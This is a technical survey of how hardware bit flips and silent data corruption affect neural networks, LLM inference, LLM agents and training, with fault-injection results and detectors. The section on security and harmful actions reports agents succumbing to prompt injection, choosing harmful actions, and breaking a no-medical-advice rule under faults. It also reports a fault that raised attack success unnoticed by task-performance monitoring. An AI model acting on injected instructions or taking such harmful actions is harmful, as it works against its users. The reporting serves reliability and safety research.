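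These results don't include a detection or false-alarm rate. A detection rate for all errors would be low because the circuit is designed to ignore many of them. The relevant coverage is the share of harmful errors that trigger a recalculation. The change in perplexity measures this only indirectly and as an average over many texts. The tests also assume that other mechanisms protect the memory and find permanent faults.

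### Range limits

A still simpler detector checks whether each layer's values stay within the range seen in fault-free runs, the same limits that Ranger uses. Suppose this range is 0 to 40. If an exponent flip turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸, the detector can raise an alarm, or it can replace the value with 40 and continue, as Ranger does. 40 is still wrong, but it is much less likely to change the network's output. The detector misses a flip that turns 12 into 24, because 24 is within the range.

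Even a detector that flags harmful errors far more often than harmless ones can raise mostly false alarms, because harmless errors are far more common. In Li and colleagues' AlexNet figures, about 80 per cent of harmful wrong values were out of range, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of harmless ones. If one wrong value in 100 changes the answer, 10,000 wrong values include 100 harmful ones, and a detector that flags out-of-range values catches about 80 of them. It may also raise up to 990 false alarms, or about 12 for each useful one.

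That is a good reason to limit the values instead of stopping the computation. Limiting them takes only a comparison or two per value and needs no recalculation. But an unusual input can produce a value outside the recorded range even when nothing is broken, and the limit then changes a correct value. The examples used to set the range therefore have to resemble the inputs the network will receive in use.

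### Diagnostic coverage in cars

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, defines diagnostic coverage as the share of a hardware part's failure rate that safety mechanisms detect or control. This is a form of mechanism coverage that weights faults by how often they occur. The standard classes coverage of 60 per cent as low, 90 per cent as medium and 99 per cent as high.

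These figures feed into two metrics for the whole hardware design. The single-point fault metric is

1 − (rate of dangerous faults that no mechanism handles) / (total failure rate of safety-related hardware)

The latent-fault metric covers faults, such as a broken error detector, that do no harm alone but stay hidden until a second fault occurs. The targets depend on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D for the most serious risks. Level A has no numerical target.

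| Level | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric |
|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | at least 90% | at least 60% |
| ASIL C | at least 97% | at least 80% |
| ASIL D | at least 99% | at least 90% |

A network's own tolerance can raise the first metric without a better detector. Suppose a chip has 1,000 failures per billion hours, and the engineers show that 700 of them cannot lead to a dangerous decision. A detector with 95 per cent coverage leaves 15 of the other 300 unhandled, so the metric is 98.5 per cent. If the engineers show this for only 400 failures, 30 remain unhandled and the metric falls to 97 per cent. Deciding which faults are critical is therefore part of the safety argument, and it requires better evidence than an average loss of accuracy.

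The standard also requires the system to react before a fault can cause a hazardous event. A test that runs when the driver starts the car can find a stuck multiplier, but it can't prevent a wrong braking decision caused by a fault that appears ten minutes later.

### Neuron coverage is something else

Software testers use "coverage" for a measure that involves no faults, called neuron coverage. In its simplest form, this is the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. If the test images activate 90 of 100 hidden units, the neuron coverage is 90 per cent. The measure is modelled on code coverage, the share of a program's instructions that a set of tests runs.

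Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, propose four more demanding criteria, adapted from a software testing rule that requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) presents a search for inputs that raise several neuron coverage measures at once. Both methods are meant to find inputs that a correctly running network handles badly. Sun and colleagues judge their tests by how many adversarial inputs the tests find.

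A test set can have full neuron coverage and still miss many hardware faults. An input can reveal that a rectified unit is stuck at zero only if it would normally activate the unit and the missing value changes the output. Neuron coverage measures only the first condition. A unit stuck at its maximum is easiest to detect with an input that should leave it inactive, but leaving a unit inactive does not count toward neuron coverage.

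## What do hardware faults do to language models and agents in use?

A language model generates text one token at a time. It first processes the whole prompt, and each of its layers stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token. These lists form the KV cache, a record of the text so far. The model then scores every possible next token and picks one, which becomes the next input. Each layer compares this token with the stored keys to calculate how much of each stored value to use, and adds a new key and value to the cache. This repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the answer.

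Because of this loop, a fault's effect depends on when it occurs. A wrong multiplication while the model generates the 40th token of an answer cannot change the first 39, but it can change all the later ones if it makes the model pick a different token.

| Wrong value | How long it lasts | Text it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate result | one pass through the model | the current token, and later ones if that token or the KV cache changes |
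| Entry in the KV cache | until the system discards the entry | every later token that draws on it |
| Weight | until the system reloads the weight | every token of every request |

### Early faults do more damage

For *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li built LLMFI, a fault injector that lets a tester choose the part of the model, the bit and when the fault occurs. Normally, one pass through the model processes the prompt and produces the first output token. LLMFI runs the last prompt token again by itself to produce the first output token in a separate stage. It always picks the token with the highest score, which makes fault-free runs repeatable.

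The researchers tested versions of Phi, DeepSeek and Gemma with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters on 13 tasks: nine multiple-choice tests, two sets of maths problems and two of programming problems. They ran ten trials per question, each time flipping one random bit in either an intermediate result (a computation fault) or a weight (a memory fault). The table gives the average accuracy of the three models on four of the tasks, in per cent.

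| Task | No fault | Prompt: result | Prompt: weight | First token: result | First token: weight | Later token: result | Later token: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 76.3 | 75.7 | 74.9 | 73.4 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 76.3 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 83.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 83.1 | 83.7 | 83.7 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 61.2 | 60.4 | 59.3 | 60.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 60.2 |
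| HumanEval (programming) | 42.4 | 40.2 | 38.2 | 38.5 | 37.4 | 42.0 | 41.9 |

Faults in the first two stages did the most damage. In multiple-choice tests the first token is the answer, so later faults can't change it. A wrong result at the first token lowered the BoolQ score by 4.2 points, because it disturbed the one calculation that decides the answer. During prompt processing, the same fault usually affects only one of many tokens.

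Weight faults did more harm in programming because the model keeps using the wrong weight for every following token. A wrong intermediate result may have no lasting effect if the model still picks the right token. The figures for later tokens probably understate the risk in long answers, because the programming tests allowed up to 512 tokens and some faults struck after the useful part of the answer had ended.

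The effect of a fault also depends on when it occurs within an answer. The researchers injected faults at chosen steps between the 2nd and the 64th, and Phi recovered less often from the early ones. They also injected 100 faults at every fourth step of one maths problem. Accuracy stayed close to 100 per cent at most steps but fell by up to 10 per cent at two of them. They suspect that such steps produce tokens the reasoning depends on, such as a number in a calculation, but they did not test this.

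### Sensitive bits and layers

Phi's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 84.0 per cent without faults to 62.8 per cent with flips in the highest exponent bit of its half-precision numbers. With flips in any other position, accuracy was between 80.5 and 92.9 per cent. The top of that range is above the fault-free accuracy, so differences of several points between the other bits may be noise.

If one bit in 16 causes nearly all the damage, two random flips in a weight should cause about twice as much damage as one. Phi's results fit this. Its average score over the 13 tasks was 65.5 per cent without faults, 64.0 with one flip and 61.9 with two, losses of 1.6 and 3.6 points.

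The models consist of about 30 similar blocks, and faults in the last three or four did slightly more harm than faults in earlier blocks. Phi's accuracy on ARC was 81.3 to 82.2 per cent with faults in the first 29 blocks and 80.2 to 80.4 per cent with faults in the last three.

Each block contains a step that widens the data to more values and a later one that narrows it again. In the last block, the widening step was the most resilient part and the narrowing step was the least resilient. Faults in the narrowing step reduced accuracy on BoolQ by 7 to 10 points, depending on the model. Huang, Di and Li conclude from this result that narrowing amplifies errors. But the narrowing step is also the last large calculation in its block, so in the last block its errors go almost directly into the token scores. The experiment cannot separate the effect of narrowing from that of position.

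Single bit flips in the KV cache lowered ARC scores by only 0.2 to 0.8 points on average, but the effect again varied by layer. Phi scored 82.5 per cent with faults in layer 8's cache and 73.3 per cent with faults in layer 9's.

The researchers tested several low-overhead protections. Generating the first token twice and comparing the copies caught 82.2 per cent of the harmful computation faults in the first two stages, and increased the time to the first token by only 3.4 per cent. Including ten worked examples in the prompt instead of none raised Phi's accuracy on ARC from 78.5 to 81.8 per cent when faults were present. Checksums on about a third of the matrix multiplications prevented 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy loss.

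Another protection, converting Phi's narrowing steps to 8-bit integers, looks less attractive. It raised accuracy under faults on ARC from 81.8 to 83.0 per cent but lowered fault-free accuracy from 85.2 to 84.4 per cent. By these figures, it improves overall accuracy only if faults affect more than about 39 per cent of answers.

### How the fault model changes the findings

For *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) ran more than 13 million fault injections, mostly on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They assumed that error-correcting memory repairs any single flipped bit, so each memory fault they injected flipped two bits of one weight before the model read the prompt. Performance fell by 2.28 per cent on average. The largest fall was 13.09 per cent under memory faults, for Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems.

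Memory faults did more harm than computation faults overall, which seems to contradict the BoolQ result for the first token. The results differ mostly because of when the faults occur. A weight that is wrong from the start corresponds to LLMFI's prompt stage, where weight faults were also worse than computation faults on 11 of the 13 tasks. Sun and colleagues traced the errors through the arithmetic and found that a wrong weight corrupts the same position in the results for every token of the prompt, while a wrong computation result at first corrupts only one token's numbers, and the next normalisation often suppresses the error before it can reach the other tokens.

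Results from the two-bit fault model apply best to memory without error correction. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) point out in *From Token Changes to Task Failures* that error-correcting memory cannot repair two flipped bits in the same word but does detect them. A GPU with this protection would normally report the error instead of continuing with the wrong weight.

The two groups also disagree about mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. In Huang, Di and Li's tests, weight faults during prompt processing lowered the ARC score of a mixture-of-experts version of Phi by 0.7 points, compared with 1.4 for ordinary Phi, because many faults landed in idle subnetworks. Sun and colleagues found a mixture-of-experts version of Llama slightly more vulnerable than an ordinary one on multiple-choice questions, but less vulnerable when generating longer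 text. They argue that the router will almost always send at least one prompt token to the faulty subnetwork, but will send most later tokens elsewhere. The two studies used different models and flipped different numbers of bits, so it is still unclear whether mixture-of-experts models are more vulnerable on multiple-choice questions.

Both groups found the router sensitive to faults. When Sun and colleagues put faults only in routers during translation, 78.6 per cent of the faults changed the choice of subnetworks. Of those, 47.4 per cent (about 37 per cent of all the router faults) also changed at least one token of the translation.

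Model size, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, made no clear difference to fault tolerance, but letting the model write out its reasoning helped. Computation faults during the reasoning barely affected the final answers to maths problems, because the model could sometimes correct a wrong step before it gave its answer.

In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the registers that GPU instructions use while six models with up to 3.2 billion parameters ran on a real chip. With one fault, 21.7 per cent of runs crashed or produced different output, and with eight faults 85.6 per cent did. If eight faults each had an independent 21.7 per cent chance of affecting a run, they would affect 85.9 per cent of runs, so the faults seem to have hardly influenced one another.

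These rates are far higher than the losses in the other two studies, mainly because of crashes. A register may hold a memory address, and a wrong address often stops the program. Flips in the lower bits silently changed the output in fewer than 1 per cent of runs but still crashed about 17 per cent. Injecting faults into weights or intermediate results cannot reproduce these address errors, because those numbers never serve as addresses. Address errors can also be silent. Among 200 silent errors that Chai and colleagues examined, 11 per cent came from reading or writing the wrong place in memory.

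The choice of test questions also matters. Sun and colleagues found maths to be the most vulnerable task, while Chai and colleagues found it to be one of the more robust. The second result comes from single problems that the models reliably solved without faults, so it is weak evidence about maths in general.

### Many flips and rare disasters

Memory that runs at low voltage can flip many bits at once. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped random weight bits at rates between one in a trillion and one in 10,000. At low rates, most of the corrupted answers were fluent but contained faulty logic. As the rate rose, models solving maths problems began to mix languages or stop too early, and finally produced meaningless tokens. Coding models changed more abruptly, and above one flip per billion bits, all their corrupted answers were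 meaningless tokens.

In a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, a rate of one flip per billion bits produces about 110 flips. At the lowest rate Wen and colleagues tested, a flip would occur about once in nine runs. They ran each setting ten times, so most of their runs at that rate probably contained no fault.

A single corrupted number can also do great damage in a format that limits the size of each error. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) applied 500 random patterns of bit flips to OPT-125M, a small model with 8-bit integer weights. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials but rose above 100 in 26 of them. The researchers then replayed the flips from some of these trials one at a time and found single bits that could cause the collapse alone. Sun and colleagues saw almost no loss on average in integer versions of Qwen2.5-7B, but that result is possible even when a few bits are disastrous.

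### A different answer can still be right

A fault can change a generated answer without making it wrong. Yamamoto and Matsuura measured how often a fault changed Qwen3-8B's answers and how often it made them wrong. They placed the fault in a part of the KV cache that many requests share. When all requests begin with the same instructions, a server can process them once and keep one copy of the result, so one flipped bit can affect every later request. In their earlier tests, the effect had not faded after 100 requests.

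They flipped either the sign bit or the highest fraction bit of a stored value, because flips in the upper exponent bits often make the text incoherent. The table shows how the fraction-bit flips affected answers that were correct without a fault.

| Task | Answers that changed | Answers that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Multiple choice with reasoning | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
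| Trivia | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

A program can change and still be correct because there are many ways to write it, but a trivia answer that changes usually names something else. The trivia figure is somewhat too high because the automatic scoring rejected some acceptable wordings. Yamamoto and Matsuura read the answers themselves and put the figure at 47 per cent.

Answers can change even without a fault, because a GPU processes several requests together and the rounding changes slightly with the combination. This alone changed 11 per cent of the programs, nearly as many as a flipped bit did, but made none of them wrong. It made 1.5 per cent of the multiple-choice answers wrong, compared with 3.8 per cent for a flipped bit. A study that counts every changed token as a failure would therefore greatly exaggerate the harm from faults.

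The harm fell mainly on questions the model already found difficult. Yamamoto and Matsuura had the model answer each question 16 times, with some randomness but without injecting faults. Questions it got wrong at least once made up 11 per cent of the trivia tests but accounted for all the harm. The wrong answers looked like the model's ordinary mistakes, so a reader would have little reason to suspect the hardware. Checksums on the cache are a better defence; they caught all 120 injected flips in the earlier tests.

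### When the output is an action

An agent is a program that lets a language model act through tools, for example to send a message or switch on a lamp. The model's output calls a tool, and the tool's response becomes part of the next prompt. An error can therefore have effects outside the model, but the agent also has a chance to detect and correct it.

Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) studied 6,814 agent runs on 218 tasks in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* More than 4,300 of the runs had a fault, which flipped two bits of one randomly chosen weight and stayed in place for the whole run. The tools worked correctly throughout. The tasks came from three benchmarks. In HomeBench, the agent sends commands to household devices. AgentDojo requires several rounds of tool use, and Agentic Misalignment puts the model in situations where it could choose a harmful action.

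On HomeBench, faults reduced the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B from 75.6 to 71.4 per cent and raised its mean output by 51.3 per cent, from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens. The main cause of the longer output was what Rubey and colleagues call token storms, in which the model repeats one token until it reaches the length limit. Across all three benchmarks, mean output grew by 38.0 per cent, and runs with token storms produced 96.0 per cent of the extra tokens. Median output rose by only 3.8 to 16.6 per cent, depending on the benchmark. A simple check for endless repetition could therefore prevent most of the extra output.

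The agents could recover only in AgentDojo, because the other two benchmarks allow a single turn. The table shows how common two kinds of error were in runs with a fault and how often the agent still completed its task.

| Model | Token storms | Task still completed | Malformed tool calls | Task still completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.3% | 0% | 11.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% | 0% | 61.4% | 25.9% |
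| Granite4.1-30B | 4.8% | 0% | 2.3% | 3.3% |

Some agents detected that a call had not had the intended effect and issued a corrected one. Others compared the failed call with the tool's required format and rewrote it. No agent recovered from a token storm, partly because AgentDojo ends a run when a turn contains no valid action. A system that allowed retries would still run them with the same faulty weight. The error rates cover only runs with faults, so the 61.4 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B may include mistakes the model also makes on fault-free hardware.

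Other faults led to valid commands with the wrong content. In examples from Qwen3.6-27B, an agent misinterpreted a number, changed a transaction without justification or reported a problem to the wrong recipient. A format check would accept all of these commands. Rubey and colleagues do not establish how common such errors are.

### Security and harmful actions

AgentDojo also tests resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a message. Random faults hardly changed how often these attacks succeeded on average.

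| Test | Model | Without faults | With faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful prompt injections | Qwen3.6-27B | 32.7% | 32.5% |
| Successful prompt injections | Qwen3.8-27B | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Successful prompt injections | Granite4.1-30B | 51.3% | 49.7% |
| Harmful actions | Qwen3.6-27B | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Harmful actions | Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| Harmful actions | Granite4.1-30B | 5.6% | 4.5% |

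With faults, harmful actions in Agentic Misalignment became more common in one model and slightly less common in the other two. Rubey and colleagues caution that more rigorous statistics are needed to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation between runs. In their data, Qwen3.8-27B completed 51.0 per cent of its AgentDojo tasks without faults and 57.0 per cent with them, and damaged weights are unlikely to explain the improvement. The fault-free rates of harmful action are also all multiples of one in 18. If they come from only 18 runs per model, the 33.3 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B has a margin of error of about 22 points, much larger than the 8.9-point rise to 42.2 per cent.

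Yamamoto and Matsuura found a similarly small average effect on a model's compliance with a rule against giving medical advice. With fraction-bit flips, the model broke the rule in 12 of 2,670 tests, always on the same two of the 89 requests. In each case, it began with the required refusal and then made a medical claim.

A single fault can have a much larger effect than the average fault. Rubey and colleagues took one fault that had already led to a successful prompt injection and repeated all the AgentDojo tests with it in place. The attacks' success rate rose from 31.0 to 43.0 per cent, while the share of tasks completed went from 56.0 to 58.0 per cent, so an operator who monitored only task performance would have seen nothing wrong. In the tests that use the messaging service Slack, attack success rose from 57.0 to 92.0 per cent, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers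 chose this fault because it had already caused harm, so the result shows that such faults exist but not how common they are.

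## What do hardware faults do to a model in training?

Unlike the weights of a finished model, weights in training change at every step, so the only clean copy to reload after a fault is an earlier checkpoint (a saved state of the run). A wrong value can persist in the weights or in Adam's optimizer state. But training can also repair the damage, and many disturbances fade, because each later step moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss, wherever the error left them.

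### One corrupted product

Suppose a linear unit should output y = 1.0 for an example with target t = 0.9, and the loss is ½(y − t)². One of the products the unit sums is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A fault flips an exponent bit in that product and changes it to 1.6, so the output rises to 2.2.

In the backward pass, the gradient for each weight into this unit is (y − t) · x, where x is the weight's input. The factor y − t is now 1.3 instead of 0.1, so the gradient for the weight whose product was wrong is 1.04 instead of 0.08. The other weights into the unit also get gradients 13 times too large, although their products were correct.

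Large models train on many machines. In data-parallel training, each machine has a copy of the model and processes different examples, and the machines average their gradients before each update. If a fault makes one machine compute a gradient of 1.04 while 99 others compute 0.08, the average is 0.0896, or 12 per cent too high. Averaging reduces the error but gives every copy the same wrong update, so comparing their weights afterwards does not detect it.

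Larger errors usually trigger gradient clipping, which limits the norm (overall size) of the gradient. If the norm ‖g‖ exceeds a limit τ, the program multiplies all gradients by τ/‖g‖. Suppose a fault gives one weight a gradient of 1,000,000 on one of 1,000 machines. Averaging across the machines reduces this to 1,000, and clipping with τ = 1 reduces it to about 1. Clipping also makes all the correct gradients about 1,000 times smaller, so the step loses nearly all the work of the other machines.

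Adam then updates its two averages and the weight. Leaving out some minor terms, the rule is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m/√v

Suppose the weight's gradient is normally 0.0001, which moves the weight by about η per step. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the faulty gradient of 1 raises m to 0.1 and √v to 0.032, so the weight moves by 3.2η. Because m fades slowly, the wrong movement adds up to about 32η over the next few dozen steps. The average v fades far more slowly. It initially makes the weight's ordinary steps about 300 times too small, and it takes about 11,500 steps to return to its usual size, or about 300 steps with β₂ = 0.95, another common setting.

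*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes experiments with two extreme cases. If the gradient norm overflows to infinity, the clipping factor τ/‖g‖ becomes zero and clipping sets every gradient to zero. The optimizer then updates all the weights using only its averages of earlier gradients. Without clipping, an enormous gradient can make v, the optimizer's running average of squared gradients, infinite, and the affected weights then stop changing.

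### Training on defective machines

For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both.

This comparison requires healthy machines to agree exactly, even in their rounding. The researchers therefore used a compiler that fixes the order of the instructions, and they confirmed that all 15 healthy machines gave identical results. Any remaining difference had to come from the defect. They then studied errors at three levels by choosing when to replace the faulty machine's values with correct ones:

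- For single computations, they compared and replaced the results after each attention or feed-forward part of the model, in both the forward and backward passes.
- For one optimizer step, they let errors run through the whole step, compared the gradients and then copied the healthy machine's weights.
- For a longer training period, they replaced nothing.

At the first level, 12 of the 15 machines made errors. On the worst machine, an average of 2.9 per cent of the values from the forward attention calculations were wrong, while another machine produced about one wrong value in 10¹⁴ in a single type of calculation. At the worst moments, the wrong values were on average more than 100 times too large or too small. The errors came in bursts separated by long periods without any.

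The gradients were affected much less. Even at the worst step on the worst machine, the error was 5.1 per cent of the size of the true gradient, and on 12 machines it never reached 2 per cent. The first-level measurements may understate how often errors occur, because stopping to compare results reduces the load on the chips. One machine rarely made errors in that test but computed a wrong gradient at every step in the second test.

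Over the longer period, the loss curves of all 15 machines looked the same as the healthy machine's, but their weights drifted away from the correct ones. One machine made no errors until step 450, and its weights then drifted about as fast as those of most of the others. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error mainly pushes training onto another path, and that the shape of the loss surface then determines how fast the paths separate.

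Hardware faults can change the course of training without making the final model worse. When the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) the language model Mistral-7B on a set of reading questions, the models from most defective machines were about as accurate as the model from a healthy machine. Their answers differed from that model's on at most 6.2 per cent of the questions, while changing the order of the training examples on a healthy machine changed 6.7 per cent of the answers. But the loss jumped on several machines. On most of them it recovered, but on one it jumped near the end of training, and the resulting model answered every test question wrongly.

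A follow-up, *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, also links the damage to training stability. Limiting the size of individual gradients reduced the drop in performance but could not prevent undefined values. It also sometimes made training worse on healthy hardware.

### Injected faults: how often and how many

Injecting errors gives researchers more control over them than studying defective machines does. Three studies from 2026 took this approach: *LLM-PRISM*, *TrainSDC* (by Xia, Xu and colleagues, on short-lived faults), and one by Altenbernd and colleagues.

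| Study | Models | Fault | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM-PRISM* | GPT-2 with 124 and 355 million parameters, full pretraining | permanent or intermittent defect in one of 16 GPUs, with error patterns from a simulated H100 | from 1 step in 1,000 to every step |
| Altenbernd and colleagues | LLaMA designs with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, up to 10,000 steps | intermittent fault that flips an input bit of matrix multiplications on a single GPU | from 1 step in 1,000 to every step |
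| Xia and colleagues | four models with 124 million to about 1 billion parameters, 800 to 950 steps from a checkpoint | transient fault that flips four bits in each of 10 to 100,000 values | 1 step in 100, or nearly every step when testing protection |

In the first two studies, rare faults did little visible harm. In *LLM-PRISM*, faults in up to 1 step in 100 left the final perplexity indistinguishable from normal, and damage appeared from 1 step in 20. In Altenbernd and colleagues' smallest model, the loss after 1,000 steps was 4.30 both without faults and with a fault in 1 step in 1,000. It rose to 4.33 at 1 in 100, 4.77 at 1 in 10 and 7.38 when every step had a fault. A single fault at step 500 had no measurable effect if it lasted one step, but raised the loss by 0.05 if it lasted nine.

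The number of values a fault corrupts can matter as much as how often faults occur. In *TrainSDC*, with a fault in nearly every step, corrupting 10 values per fault raised the final loss of the two larger models by about 0.02, while corrupting 100,000 made training collapse.

*LLM-PRISM* comprises 7,664 complete training runs, of which 57 to 76 per cent, depending on the model and number format, ended within 1 per cent of the normal perplexity. These shares depend on the fault rates the researchers chose, so they do not give the odds for a real cluster. For the smaller model, the outcomes were as follows:

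| Number format | Perplexity within 1% of normal | Perplexity changed by more than 1% | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit half precision | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| 8-bit floating point | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

The study ranks the 8-bit format as the most resilient because the runs that don't crash end close to normal, but this format also has the most crashes. The ranking makes sense for an operator who is worried about unnoticed damage, since a crashed run can restart from a checkpoint. In half precision with a fault at every step, the median perplexity was almost normal, at 28.58, but the worst 5 per cent of runs ended above 192.

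### Which errors fade

The studies seem to disagree about where faults do the most harm. Altenbernd and colleagues found that measurable damage to the final loss came almost entirely from faults in the backward pass. In *LLM-PRISM*, faults in the results of the forward pass were among the most harmful, while faults in the weight gradients did little harm.

Part of the difference comes from how the studies group the calculations. The backward pass computes gradients for a layer's weights and for its inputs, and passes the input gradients on to earlier layers. Faults in the input gradients were harmful in *LLM-PRISM* too. Faults in the weight gradients were mild there because the training program averaged those gradients over 16 GPUs, 15 of them healthy, whereas Altenbernd and colleagues used only one GPU. Altenbernd and colleagues also used smaller faults in the forward pass. They flipped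 one bit at a fixed position, while *LLM-PRISM* used patterns that can corrupt a whole row of a matrix.

Xia and colleagues studied faults in the forward pass more closely, comparing the highest loss after a fault with the loss at the end of the run. Faults in the attention values, the feed-forward part and the output of a whole block caused high peaks, but normalisation and later updates reduced the damage. Faults in the queries or keys, which the model compares with each other, barely raised the loss at first but left the largest deviation at the end. An error there directs the model's attention to the wrong tokens without producing unusually large values, and training then adjusts the weights to fit this error. The pattern held when the researchers changed the layer, the fault rate and the number of corrupted values.

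In the backward pass, the damage depended little on which part of the model was hit and more on the size of the gradients. Small gradients have more zeros in their exponents, so a bit flip is more likely to enlarge them. To counter this, the researchers multiplied the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divided the gradients by the same number before the update. This scaling leaves a correct update unchanged but makes a flip more likely to shrink a gradient. With 10 wrong values per fault, scaling alone removed at least 95 per cent of the rise in final loss. Most of the damage in that test must therefore have come from the backward pass, as Altenbernd and colleagues would predict, even though about half the faults were in the forward pass.

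Studies so far show no clear effect of model size. In half precision, perplexity changed in 13.8 per cent of runs with the larger GPT-2 and 11.0 per cent with the smaller one. In the LLaMA tests, faults in about 1 step in 100 raised the final loss by 0.11, 0.12 and 0.08, from the smallest model to the largest, but the largest had only three runs and a different mix of flipped bits. The follow-up to Ma and colleagues' work reports undefined values when training larger models. None of the injection studies went far beyond a billion parameters, so their thresholds may not hold for models hundreds of times larger.

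### How often clusters corrupt training

The best field evidence comes from *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* by Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), who monitored 35 million GPU-hours of language-model training at ByteDance. They confirmed 18 incidents of silent data corruption on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three incidents led to a visible failure, such as an undefined loss.

That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. Google reported a similar rate for its own chips in *Gemini* (2023), where it expected corruption to affect training every week or two. Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, or one every nine days. According to Tung and colleagues, these were 1.4 per cent of the run's unexpected GPU interruptions. Meta's count includes only corruption that visibly interrupted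 training. If five in six incidents were silent, as at ByteDance, about 30 more would have gone unnoticed in Meta's run.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) counts corrupted steps instead of incidents. Google repeated about 0.25 per cent of the training steps because their measurements looked suspicious, and 6 per cent of these repeats confirmed a hardware error, so about one step in 6,700 was confirmed corrupt. This rate is higher than the incident counts might suggest, but one defective chip can corrupt many steps.

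Every incident that Lei and colleagues detected recurred on the same GPU, though not on every run. On one defective GPU, only one of 50 identical training runs went wrong. As the operators removed faulty GPUs, incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to 5 in the second. The monitoring could also have caught transient faults but found none, which suggests that intermittent defects, like those modelled in the first two injection studies, are the more important fault model for data centres.

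The defects also appear late. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs, also from ByteDance. Tests before deployment had revealed only a quarter of the confirmed cases, and 40 per cent emerged after about a year of use. The first wrong value came from the standard matrix-multiplication program on only four of the 23 GPUs, and those four multiplied incorrectly only in formats other than bfloat16 and half precision. Others first failed in attention, normalisation or the movement of data. Experiments that inject faults only into matrix multiplications do not cover these failures.

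Some hardware faults look like software bugs. In one case, a GPU miscounted the tokens meant for each subnetwork of a mixture-of-experts model. The program later stopped because two arrays had different shapes, although the line of code that reported the error was correct.

### Catching corruption during training

Zheng and colleagues compared several detectors on real defective GPUs and on faults injected into training. Their own system, SDCHunter, splits the machines into two groups, has both process the same data, and compares compact fingerprints of the results. When the fingerprints differ, SDCHunter repeats the step on the suspect machines and compares every layer with a healthy group to find the faulty GPU.

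| Method | Defective GPUs caught | Injected faults caught | Average delay | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's hardware tests | 30% | not tested | – | run offline |
| GPU-Burn, a stress test | 20% | not tested | – | run offline |
| Loss or gradient norm | 25% | 16% (loss), 17% (norm) | 127 and 109 steps | none |
| Limits on optimizer state | 50% | 33% | 25 steps | 1% |
| Repeating and comparing (SDCHunter) | 100% | 91% | 3 steps | 3.9% |

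The 91 per cent for injected faults is better evidence than the 100 per cent, because the comparison behind the 100 per cent includes only GPUs already confirmed as defective. In production, the system starts only after a visible anomaly, such as a jump in the loss, so it cannot find a fault that never causes one.

Device tests often miss faults because many defects appear only with particular programs and input values, and because the GPUs being tested have already passed earlier tests. In a trial by Lei and colleagues, the vendor's tests found two of eight machines known to be faulty, although an earlier report had put the tests' success rate at about 70 per cent.

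Their own system, AEGIS, checks training continuously. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and compute them again in the backward pass. AEGIS compares fingerprints of the two versions, which should be identical. Because the program already does the second calculation, the check adds little work. This comparison found 12 of the 18 incidents, and checksums and related warnings found the other six. AEGIS caught all eight faulty machines in the trial, and in production it slowed training by 0.86 per cent. The researchers know of one faulty GPU that it missed, in a part of the model it did not check, and they cannot rule out others.

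Ma and colleagues tried checksums on their machines without success, possibly because of rounding in bfloat16. AEGIS adds up its checksums in 32 bits before the chip rounds the results, and checksums of the rounded values located none of the incidents at ByteDance. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that Ma's checksums failed for another reason, that the faults were outside the matrix-multiplication circuits.

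*SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, executes every operation twice. It reduces the extra running time to between 3 and 14 per cent by reusing the recomputation in the backward pass and using idle GPU time. Repeating work on the same chip can still miss a defect that gives the same wrong result both times. Ma and colleagues propose an additional copy of the model on other hardware, which would repeat a different machine's work at each step.

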